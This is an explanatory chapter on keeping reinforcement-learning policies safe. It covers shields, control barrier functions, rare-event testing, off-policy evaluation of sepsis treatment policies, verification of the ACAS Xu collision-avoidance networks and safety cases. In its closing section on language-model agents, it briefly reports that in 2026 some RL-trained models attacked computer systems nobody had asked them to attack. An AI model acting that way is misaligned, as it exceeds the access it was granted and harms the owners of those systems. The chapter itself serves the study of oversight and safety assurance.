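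Some researchers accept that a policy will breach its limits during training. Wagner and colleagues, for example, assume that training takes place in a simulator, where breaches do no damage. Others try to reduce the breaches. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) improves the policy's safety in small steps instead of forcing it to meet the limit at once, and reports more stable early training. But an algorithm that learns what causes a breach only from experience cannot avoid the first one.

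### Shields

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those it classes as unsafe. In the sepsis study, for example, the shield replaced every treatment that was not optimal. A shield needs information from another source to prevent the first fall.

The shield in RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses a separate backup policy that aims only to avoid harm. For each proposed action, the shield calculates the probability of ever reaching an error state if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below a threshold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. With a threshold of 1%, the shield would reject every trip through the robot's yard and send the robot along the corridor.

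A fixed threshold is not enough when the agent can take several risks in one run. In the yard with the gate, each attempt has a 2% chance of a collision and a 49% chance of sending the robot back to the depot. A shield with a 2.5% threshold would accept every attempt, because the robot could always use the corridor next time. But a robot that keeps trying the yard has a 3.9% total risk of collision.

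Goodall and Belardinelli therefore divide a total risk budget among the steps. They prove that if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, and the backup policy's risk is below the budget from the start, the total risk stays within the budget. The result holds regardless of which actions the main policy proposes, so it can cover a badly trained neural network.

Dividing the budget equally among all steps usually makes the shield too cautious. In practice, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each step and carries the rest forward. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt at the yard would leave about 3.1%, and the second about 1.1%. The shield would then refuse a third attempt, and the robot's total risk would be about 3%.

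How soon the protection begins depends on what the shield knows beforehand:

- If it has the transition probabilities, it can protect the agent from the first step.
- If it has to estimate them, its guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- If it learns the probability of harm directly, without a model, the proof covers only the policy it eventually reaches.

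The main policy also has to learn from rejections, or it may keep proposing a dangerous action with a high estimated reward. RECREG gives each rejected action a value of 0, which is the lowest possible because the method assumes rewards are never negative.

### Control barrier functions

Robots that move continuously often use a different kind of check. A control barrier function $h$ measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive in safe positions, 0 at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near an obstacle, $h$ can be the gap between them. The filter used by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, accepts a velocity $v$ at position $x$ if

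$$\nabla h(x)^\top v \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, so the robot may approach the obstacle at a speed of at most α times the remaining gap. With α = 1 per second, the limit is 1 m/s when the gap is 1 m and 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m. Even at the maximum speed, the gap shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches 0.

If the policy commands a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that meets the condition. A robot heading straight for the obstacle at 1.5 m/s from 1 m away slows to 1 m/s. Any sideways motion stays the same. The filter needs the obstacle's position, a formula for $h$, and a model of how commands move the robot, but it does not need the rewards or a backup policy.

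#### What happens when the filter is removed

Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles. Some trained with the filter, some with a penalty for proposing actions that violated the barrier condition, and some with both. The table shows how many of 1,000 random test environments the robots completed.

| Training | With the filter in tests | Without the filter in tests |
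|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robots trained with only the filter did worse when it was removed than those that had never had one. The filter corrected their mistakes during training, so they did not learn to avoid making them. The combined method largely solved this problem, but removing the filter still raised its failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

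Without a filter, most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, since the 0.8-percentage-point difference between the two best results in the last column could be due to chance. The gap was larger (91.7% against 87.6%) when the researchers trained the robots with random disturbances in their motion.

#### The humanoid experiments

The team then used the combined method to train a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, in simulation. To keep the robot from hitting its toes on stairs, they used the distance between the moving foot and the next step's vertical face as a barrier. They tested the trained policies on the real robot without a filter, because errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and motion make a filter hard to run reliably.

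The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed into them. It also climbed stairs made of wooden pallets and several outdoor staircases, without a camera view of the steps. On stairs 30 cm high, a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled, whereas the new policy climbed up and down. These tests show that the behavior can transfer from simulation to a real machine, but the paper does not give the number of attempts, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

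### Choosing only among safe controllers

Another option is to give the policy only safe actions to choose from. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a position and hover. The policy chose from a table of controllers instead of controlling the motors directly. Each controller was designed to keep the quadcopter inside a forward-invariant set, which is a set of states that a system never leaves if it starts inside.

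A policy trained with DQN was compared with one that chose controllers at random from the same table. Each policy was tested in 40 simulated flights.

| Measure | Trained policy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1,873 | −2,353 |
| Average number of controller switches | 27 | 987 |
| Largest pitch angle in any flight | 0.314 rad (18.0°) | 0.328 rad (18.8°) |
| Unsafe flights | 0 | 0 |

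Training greatly improved the policy's return but barely changed the quadcopter's largest forward or backward tilt. In this experiment, the set of controllers, rather than training, kept the quadcopter safe.

The evidence for the safety claim has two gaps. First, with no failures in 40 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Second, the proof treats each controller separately, with its own measure of distance from the target state. Switching between controllers that are stable on their own can make a system unstable, and the proof does not rule this out. The random policy switched frequently without a failure, which is encouraging experimental evidence but does not prove that switching is safe.

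### Interlocks at a gas plant

Industrial plants have long used a simpler protection called an interlock, a fixed rule that closes a valve or stops a machine when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the controller commands. In 2025, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that reinforcement learning agents were helping to control the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The plant's existing interlocks remain in place.

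The companies reported savings in chemicals, steam and electricity, which measure efficiency rather than risk. The interlocks limit the damage a bad command can do, but only for the measurements and limits that the plant's engineers chose.

### Wrong models and hidden states

A shield's guarantee applies only to the model it uses. If that model puts the collision rate in the yard at 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, a shield with a 1% threshold allows every trip there, and the robot's actual risk is twice the threshold.

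Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how accurate an estimated model must be. For a threshold of 1% and harm that can take up to 10 steps to appear, the estimated probabilities of the next states may be off by at most 0.1 percentage points for any action. To estimate the yard's 2% collision rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the robot would need about 19,600 trips and would collide about 390 times. Learning a shield's model in the real environment can therefore cause much of the harm the shield is meant to prevent.

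Barrier functions have the same weakness. Suppose a slippery floor carries the robot towards an obstacle at 0.1 m/s, on top of the velocity it commands. With α = 1 per second, the filter reduces the robot's commanded speed towards the obstacle to zero as the gap closes, but the floor keeps moving the robot until it hits the obstacle. A safety margin of more than 10 cm would prevent this collision, but designers can only choose a sufficient margin if they know how large such errors can be.

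Hidden states can make a correct average risk misleading. For example, if the risk of a trip is 2% on average but 20% when a forklift is in the yard, a shield that has a 5% threshold and cannot detect the forklift accepts every trip, including those with four times the permitted risk.

Sometimes the missing information is about the past, and the shield can record it. In the Atari game Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The current screen does not show how long ago the pickup happened, so the rule needs a counter. Their version for neural networks instead uses a learned model to summarise the history. This version reduced violations in tests, but its guarantee depends on the model being accurate.

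### When no action is safe

A shield can only choose among the available actions. In the sepsis benchmark, the lowest possible risk of death was about 12.5%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% would reject every treatment for a typical new patient. It could at best choose the treatment with the lowest risk, which would still exceed the threshold.

An agent can also lose its safe options while it still meets the filter's condition. Suppose a robot's barrier function $h$ depends only on the gap to an obstacle, with α = 2 per second. At a gap of 1 m, the filter allows a speed of 2 m/s. If the robot can slow down by at most 1 m/s each second, it needs 2 m to stop, so it will crash. The error is in the filter's model, which treats the robot's speed as something that can change instantly. Including the stopping distance in $h$ prevents this by making the filter intervene earlier.

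RECREG avoids this problem by checking whether the backup policy can still prevent harm, but it must check far enough ahead. If a shield checks only the next ten steps and a collision becomes unavoidable twelve steps before it happens, the shield can intervene too late for the backup policy to prevent it.

When every step carries some danger, an algorithm can still be designed to delay harm for as long as possible. Lin and colleagues do this by adding an emergency controller to the regular controller that handles the task. The emergency controller maximises the long-run share of runs that survive each further step, assuming that the regular controller takes the worst possible action. Raising this share from 99.9% to 99.99% would increase the probability of surviving 1,000 steps from about 37% to 90%.

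### What caution costs

Limiting what a policy may do usually reduces its return, and the loss depends on how precisely the limit targets the danger. Under a 1% limit on average risk, the robot can get a return of 9.75. A shield that applies the same 1% limit to each trip keeps the robot out of the yard completely, so its return is 9.7.

The way a shield distributes risk can matter more. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another shield that is given the transition probabilities, on four small tasks. Both met the required safety levels to within sampling error, but RECREG had higher returns on all four. On one task with a required safety level of 99%, RECREG's return was 26.3 and ProbShield's was 19.0.

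Each further tightening of a limit can also reduce the return by more than the last. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than lowering it from 35 to 25.

Better information can reduce both the danger and the reward lost by avoiding it. A shield that could detect the forklift would block the yard only when the forklift was there. The robot would then earn 9.97 without collisions, just as it would if it could see the forklift.

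## Estimating the risk of a trained policy

An operator who sets a limit on a policy's risk also has to check that the trained policy stays within it. If the environment is too large or too poorly understood for a model checker, evaluators have to estimate the risk from test runs. This usually takes far more runs than estimating the return.

### Why risk takes more runs than return

The returns of the delivery robot's yard policy have a variance of 1.96, so their standard deviation is 1.4. The average return over $n$ runs has a standard error of 1.4/√$n$ and lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true mean in 95% of tests. Estimating the mean return to within 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore takes (1.96 × 1.4/0.1)² ≈ 750 runs.

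Suppose the operator also wants evidence that some other policy collides in fewer than one run in a million. If the true collision rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ for small $p$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad pn = \ln 20 \approx 3.$$

After $n$ runs without a collision, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate per run is below 3/$n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, evaluators need three million runs without a collision. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would need 82 years. If one collision occurs, evaluators need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. If engineers retrain the policy after the collision, the count starts again because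 the earlier runs came from a different policy.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind discuss a similar case in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A car company decides that one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth using only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to show this.

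The rule of three gives only an upper limit. To estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, evaluators need to observe around 100 failures, because the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Evaluators would need about 2,800 runs on average to observe one failure, and about 280,000 to observe 100. At the same rate, 50 trials with a real robot would have less than a 2% chance of including any failure.

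### Importance sampling

Evaluators can save runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. This method is called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of starting situation $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimated risk is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio $P/Q$ is the importance weight. A situation that is ten times as common in the tests as in normal use has a weight of 0.1.

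In the forklift example, the forklift is in the yard on one trip in ten, and the robot collides only on those trips, 20% of the time. Ordinary testing needs about 4,900 trips to estimate the 2% risk with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If testers put the forklift in the yard on every trip and give each collision a weight of 0.1, they need only 400. If the forklift appeared once in 10,000 trips, the same relative accuracy would take about five million ordinary trips, but still only 400 with the forklift present on every trip.

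The testers have to know how often the forklift appears in normal use. If it appears twice as often as they think, the true risk is twice their estimate. The 400 trips also include almost as many collisions as the 4,900 ordinary trips, about 80 compared with about 98, so the testers still need a simulator or a padded dummy.

#### When the tests miss a cause of failure

The estimate is correct on average only if $Q$ gives some probability to every situation in which the policy can fail. If that probability is very small, the estimate is still unreliable. Suppose pedestrians cause a collision on 1% of the trips without a forklift, which raises the true risk to 2.9%, but the testers leave the forklift out of only one test in 1,000. Then 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of including no collision with a pedestrian, and the estimate will be around 2%. In the other 1% of cases, one such collision has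 a weight of 900 and raises the estimate above 90%.

A common protection is to draw some of the tests from the normal distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights. If 10% of the tests are ordinary trips, no weight can exceed 10. A series of 1,000 tests would then include about 90 trips without a forklift, and each collision among them would add one percentage point to the estimate.

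Adaptive methods adjust $Q$ as they discover failures, so they can concentrate on the first kind they find. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests this on an artificial problem with three failure regions, using 100 million ordinary samples to establish the true probability. A method whose test distribution had thin tails missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A distribution that placed more tests far from the known failures reduced the problem.

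### Learning where a policy fails

Testers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure $f(x)$ from the starting situation $x$. The final policy may fail too rarely to provide training data for this network, so they used failures from earlier in the policy's training, when it was weaker. This works if the weaker versions fail in situations similar to those where the final policy fails. The predicted probabilities can all be too high, as long as the network ranks the situations correctly by danger.

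To search for a failure, the method draws many starting situations, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. To estimate the risk, it uses importance sampling with $Q(x)$ proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If the predictions are right, this choice minimizes the variance of the estimate. Because of the square root, a situation with a 4% chance of failure gets twice the emphasis of one with a 1% chance.

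The method was tested in two simulators. In the first, a car had to avoid hitting the wall of a race track whose shape varied. In the second, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random initial posture.

| Measure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
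| Runs to estimate the risk, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows show medians over five policies, each averaged over repeated searches. The last two rows show how many runs were needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true risk 95% of the time. Directed search found a humanoid failure in 6 minutes on average, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the failure predictor took another 70 minutes.

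Developers trained the humanoid policy on fewer than 300,000 runs. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing a policy on as many runs as it was trained on could therefore wrongly suggest that it never falls.

Random testing can also fail to show which policy is safer. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random test runs in total, 36 had never failed, so the tests gave no reason to choose one of those 36 over another. Using importance sampling with the same number of runs, they selected a policy that failed less than a third as often as the one they would choose on average with random testing.

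Replaying the starting situations that caused failures in training is a simpler search method, but it can miss other situations that cause failures. One of the five humanoid policies did not fail in any of the old situations, although it could still fall. The learned predictor can also miss failures if the final policy fails in ways that its weaker versions did not. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

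Newer methods use generative models to propose test situations. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and shifts its output towards situations with a high failure score. The paper proves that this shift is a form of importance sampling and makes failures more likely when they score higher than other outcomes. It also defines a rare failure as one that needs both a rare situation and bad luck within it. If a forklift appears on one trip in 1,000 and the robot hits it on one in 1,000 of those trips, the risk is one in a million. Testing only with the forklift cuts the collision-free runs needed from three million to 3,000.

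A search that finds a failure shows that the policy can fail, but not how often. If the search finds nothing, the policy may still fail in situations the search did not cover.

### Testing the decisions that matter most

With a model of the environment, testers can sometimes prove that a policy is safe after looking at only a few of its decisions. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that calculates, for each state, the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all policies that agree with the decisions seen so far. The method then ranks the states by how much the choice of action can change the highest probability, checks which actions the policy takes in the top-ranked states, and recalculates the probabilities. If the lowest probability for a state meets the safety requirement, the policy is safe from that state onward, whatever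 it does in the untested states.

The robot has only one action on the approach road, so that state's rank is 0. The choice at the depot changes the probability of staying safe by two percentage points. If the policy takes the corridor, this single answer proves that the policy is safe from both states.

Pranger and colleagues tested two DQN policies on a small grid with lava and slippery tiles. The grid has 196 states, counting the direction the agent faces. They trained the first policy from one fixed starting position. After using the method to examine 33 of its decisions, they had proved it safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. When they picked states at random instead, they had to examine almost all of them. They trained the second policy from random starting positions, and it was safe in every state from which safety was possible.

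The method also revealed flaws in policies that others had designed to be safe. These policies flew a simulated drone among buildings, in a model with 25,517 states, and needed at least a 95% probability of avoiding collisions. In the two strongest of five wind settings, they missed this threshold when starting from 15 and 775 states, respectively, even though a different policy would have met it.

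For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the team grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five, but the result was no longer a proof, because an untested state in a group could still be unsafe. The method also works only for deterministic policies, and any proof applies only to the model.

### Estimating risk from someone else's records

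Doctors cannot let an untested policy treat thousands of patients to see how many die. Researchers therefore use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions that other people made. The standard approach uses importance weights again, this time for actions. If the doctors' policy is $\pi_b$ and the new policy is $\pi_e$, a record has the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

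If the new policy is deterministic, a record's weight is 0 if the doctors made any decision that the new policy would not have made, so only records in which every decision matches remain usable. The table shows how many of 10,000 records would remain on average if the doctors matched the new policy with the same probability at each decision.

| Match at each decision | Usable records, 10 decisions | Usable records, 20 decisions |
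|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |

If there are ten usable records and no deaths among them, the true risk of death could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The method therefore works best for policies that differ little from existing practice.

Even when many records have some weight, a few can dominate the result. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If 100 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 101 records count as only about four. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 0.21% in a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The records of 44,894 patients carried about as much information as 94, even though each involved only two decisions.

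Weighted importance sampling can reduce the variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but introduces a bias. Fitted Q-evaluation can also reduce the variance by learning the new policy's value function from all the records, but the function must be accurate for actions that doctors rarely took.

### The AI Clinician

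In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark follows their approach. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and used policy iteration to find the best policy for the resulting model. They estimated, using weighted importance sampling, that the policy's value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

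The second finding could occur even if the recommendations had no benefit. Suppose 5% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die under any treatment. If 80% of the patients whose doses match the recommendations are mild cases, 12% of those patients will die. In a group with only 20% mild cases, 33% will die.

#### Objections before and after publication

Months before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had examined how reliable such evaluations are. Komorowski and two of his coauthors on the AI Clinician were also on this team. They trained similar policies on records of 19,275 sepsis patients and found several problems:

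- The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm preferred an option with almost no data.
- When the team grouped the same patients into 100 states again from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the old one on only about 26% of treatments.
- An estimate based on a learned model was too good to be true. On the scale they used, a policy under which nobody died would score about 50, and the model-based estimate was about 70.
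- The estimates for the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment overlapped so much that it was hard to say which was best.

In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician itself. In their analysis, a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors. They also questioned the quality of the data and the four-hour intervals between decisions, which are long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

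The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), attributes the no-drug policy's high score to the weighting. Only patients who received no drugs match that policy, and they are the healthiest. The team argues that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also point out that Jeter's group used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They concede that four-hour intervals are coarse and call them an initial compromise with the available data.

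The explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it also confirms that the weighting can make a policy look good by selecting healthier patients. Recommending more vasopressors rules out one form of this bias but not all of them. Whether bias remains depends on which patients' complete treatment happened to match the policy and whether the 750 states capture how ill those patients were.

As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended treatment, so the policy seldom recommends something that doctors almost never do. However, each record contains about 14 decisions, so even if doctors followed the policy half the time, only about one record in 16,000 would match it throughout. The team also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%,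 compared with 22.5% in reality. This supports the model for treatments that doctors often chose, but is weak evidence about those they rarely chose.

Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

#### Later evidence

Rhee found a further source of error in the reward. In the stroke study, the reward was lower for patients who were more disabled after three months, but that disability depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. By fitted Q-evaluation, one version of the learned policy appeared better than the doctors by 0.0101 ($p = 0.0002$). Rhee then predicted disability and early deterioration from each patient's condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The apparent advantage fell to 0.0025, which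 could easily be due to chance.

Rhee, who works for a company that develops medical AI, presents this adjustment as a stress test rather than an estimate of the true benefit, because it can remove part of a real treatment effect. Even so, a very small $p$-value was not enough to establish an improvement. Estimates taken directly from the learned value function were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

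Some recent work measures how often a policy agrees with doctors instead of estimating patient outcomes. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports that a new method agrees with doctors on 86.4% of the final treatment decisions, compared with 75% for an older method. This shows that the policy resembles current practice at those times, but not whether more patients would survive.

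In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied how a system's advice affects doctors' decisions. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 intensive care physicians in the United States. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The physicians therefore corrected much of the bad advice, although the experiment involved no actual treatment.

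Judging such advice is difficult even in an experiment, because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated hospital room, used an independent panel of specialists to confirm which recommendations counted as unsafe. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records, and autonomous use would require stronger evidence. Another review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, finds that most AI models for intensive care have not progressed beyond development or validation.

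### Airborne collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an approaching aircraft and tell them how to avoid it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS, which used rules that engineers had written by hand.

The developers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. In the version for large passenger aircraft, the state includes the difference in altitude, both climb rates, the time until the aircraft come close horizontally, and the current advice to the pilot. The actions are advice such as "climb" or "descend", or no alert. A near collision has a very large penalty, while alerts and changes of advice have small ones. The developers then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, as value iteration does, to compute a table of the expected penalty for each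 action in each state. The system did not learn by trial and error, and its policy is optimal for the model apart from small numerical errors.

The developers still had to assess the policy's safety separately, because the model simplifies how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and because "optimal" depends on the penalties the developers chose. If the penalty for unnecessary alerts is higher, the best policy gives fewer of them and accepts more risk.

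#### Simulated encounters and risk ratios

Analysts used radar recordings to build statistical models of how aircraft meet, then simulated large numbers of encounters with and without the system. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{near collision with the system})}{\Pr(\text{near collision without it})}$$

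Suppose 2,000 of a million simulated encounters end in a near collision without a collision avoidance system and 200 do with it, giving a risk ratio of 0.1. Those 200 might include 180 near collisions that the system failed to prevent (unresolved risk) and 20 that happened only because a pilot followed its advice (induced risk), so analysts report the two risks separately. The ratio alone doesn't give the number of near collisions per flight hour, which also depends on how often such encounters occur.

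The simulations also helped the developers to adjust the costs in the MDP.

#### A proof about the table

Simulations cover only a sample of encounters. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a proof tool to work out the conditions under which a piece of advice is safe for every path the pilot could take while following it. They then compared these conditions with the ACAS X table.

As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from meeting, when an alert advises one pilot to climb. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then climbs at 25 feet per second. When they meet, the aircraft are 15 × 25 = 375 feet apart, which is more than 100 feet, so the advice is safe. If the alert comes only 8 seconds before they meet, the gap is 75 feet and the advice is not safe.

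Jeannin and colleagues found that the table's advice met their conditions in most of the states they examined, but they found counterexamples. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot follows the advice within a fixed time. It does not show how often either assumption fails.

#### Verifying the neural-network version

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, advises left or right turns. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in a few megabytes. With this approximation, small errors in value can again change which action looks best.

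In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons. A neuron is active if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, and a computer can check a statement about it with standard methods. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of active neurons. Reluplex avoids trying them all by considering a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to.

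Reluplex proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof covers every input in those ranges, which no number of tests could do. Reluplex also disproved another statement by finding an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

Proofs of this kind cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not establish that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter, in which each piece of advice changes the next input. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters in 2022. They made assumptions that favored the system, namely that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice at once, and the other aircraft flew straight, but they still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks they examined were an early prototype, but many earlier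 papers had proved statements about the same networks.

### Combining the evidence in a safety argument

Each of these methods leaves something out, so engineers in safety-critical industries combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York propose a procedure for learned policies in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Their method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

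1. Define the safety requirements of the whole system.
2. Translate them into requirements for the policy.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and an independent verification.
4. Train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Let a separate team verify the policy.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it. If the policy fails at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

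Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The verification team tested it from random positions and from positions close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified Markov chain from 5,000 further runs and analysed it with a model checker.

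| Test | Missions completed | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checker | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The example shows why a safety case should include targeted tests, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 500 runs, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 65%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle completes at least 60% of missions. The result of 57.6% doesn't establish that the rate is below 60% either.

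The average time in unsafe zones doesn't show that the vehicle keeps to the 20-step limit, because some missions can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. Evaluators would have to count those missions.

#### What regulators have said

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that no longer change in use. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in operation. Test results for a fixed policy remain valid as long as its environment stays the same, whereas a policy that keeps learning can become riskier than the version that passed the tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not yet reinforcement learning.

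In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance for AI-enabled medical devices that their makers plan to update. A manufacturer can describe the planned changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

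## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that writes software or operates a computer is also a policy. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, and in 2026 some of these models attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The definitions of return and risk still apply to these agents, but most methods for calculating either do not, because nobody can formally specify the environment.

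### Text as observation and action

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the observation and the next token is the action, which the model usually samples from these probabilities. When the model only generates text, the environment does little more than add each token to the text.

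The model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It writes a command, the tool carries it out, and the result is added to the text as a new observation. The environment now includes everything those commands can affect and the program that grades the work. The agent sees only what its tools return, so the state is partly hidden. The reward often comes at the end, for example 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

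With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Backgammon also has too many positions to list, but a page of rules is enough to describe it. Nobody knows all the rules of the environment in which an agent with tools acts. The effect of a command can depend on a flaw that the software's developers have not found. An MDP written in advance would then have the wrong transition probabilities for that command, and a model checker would compute the wrong risk.

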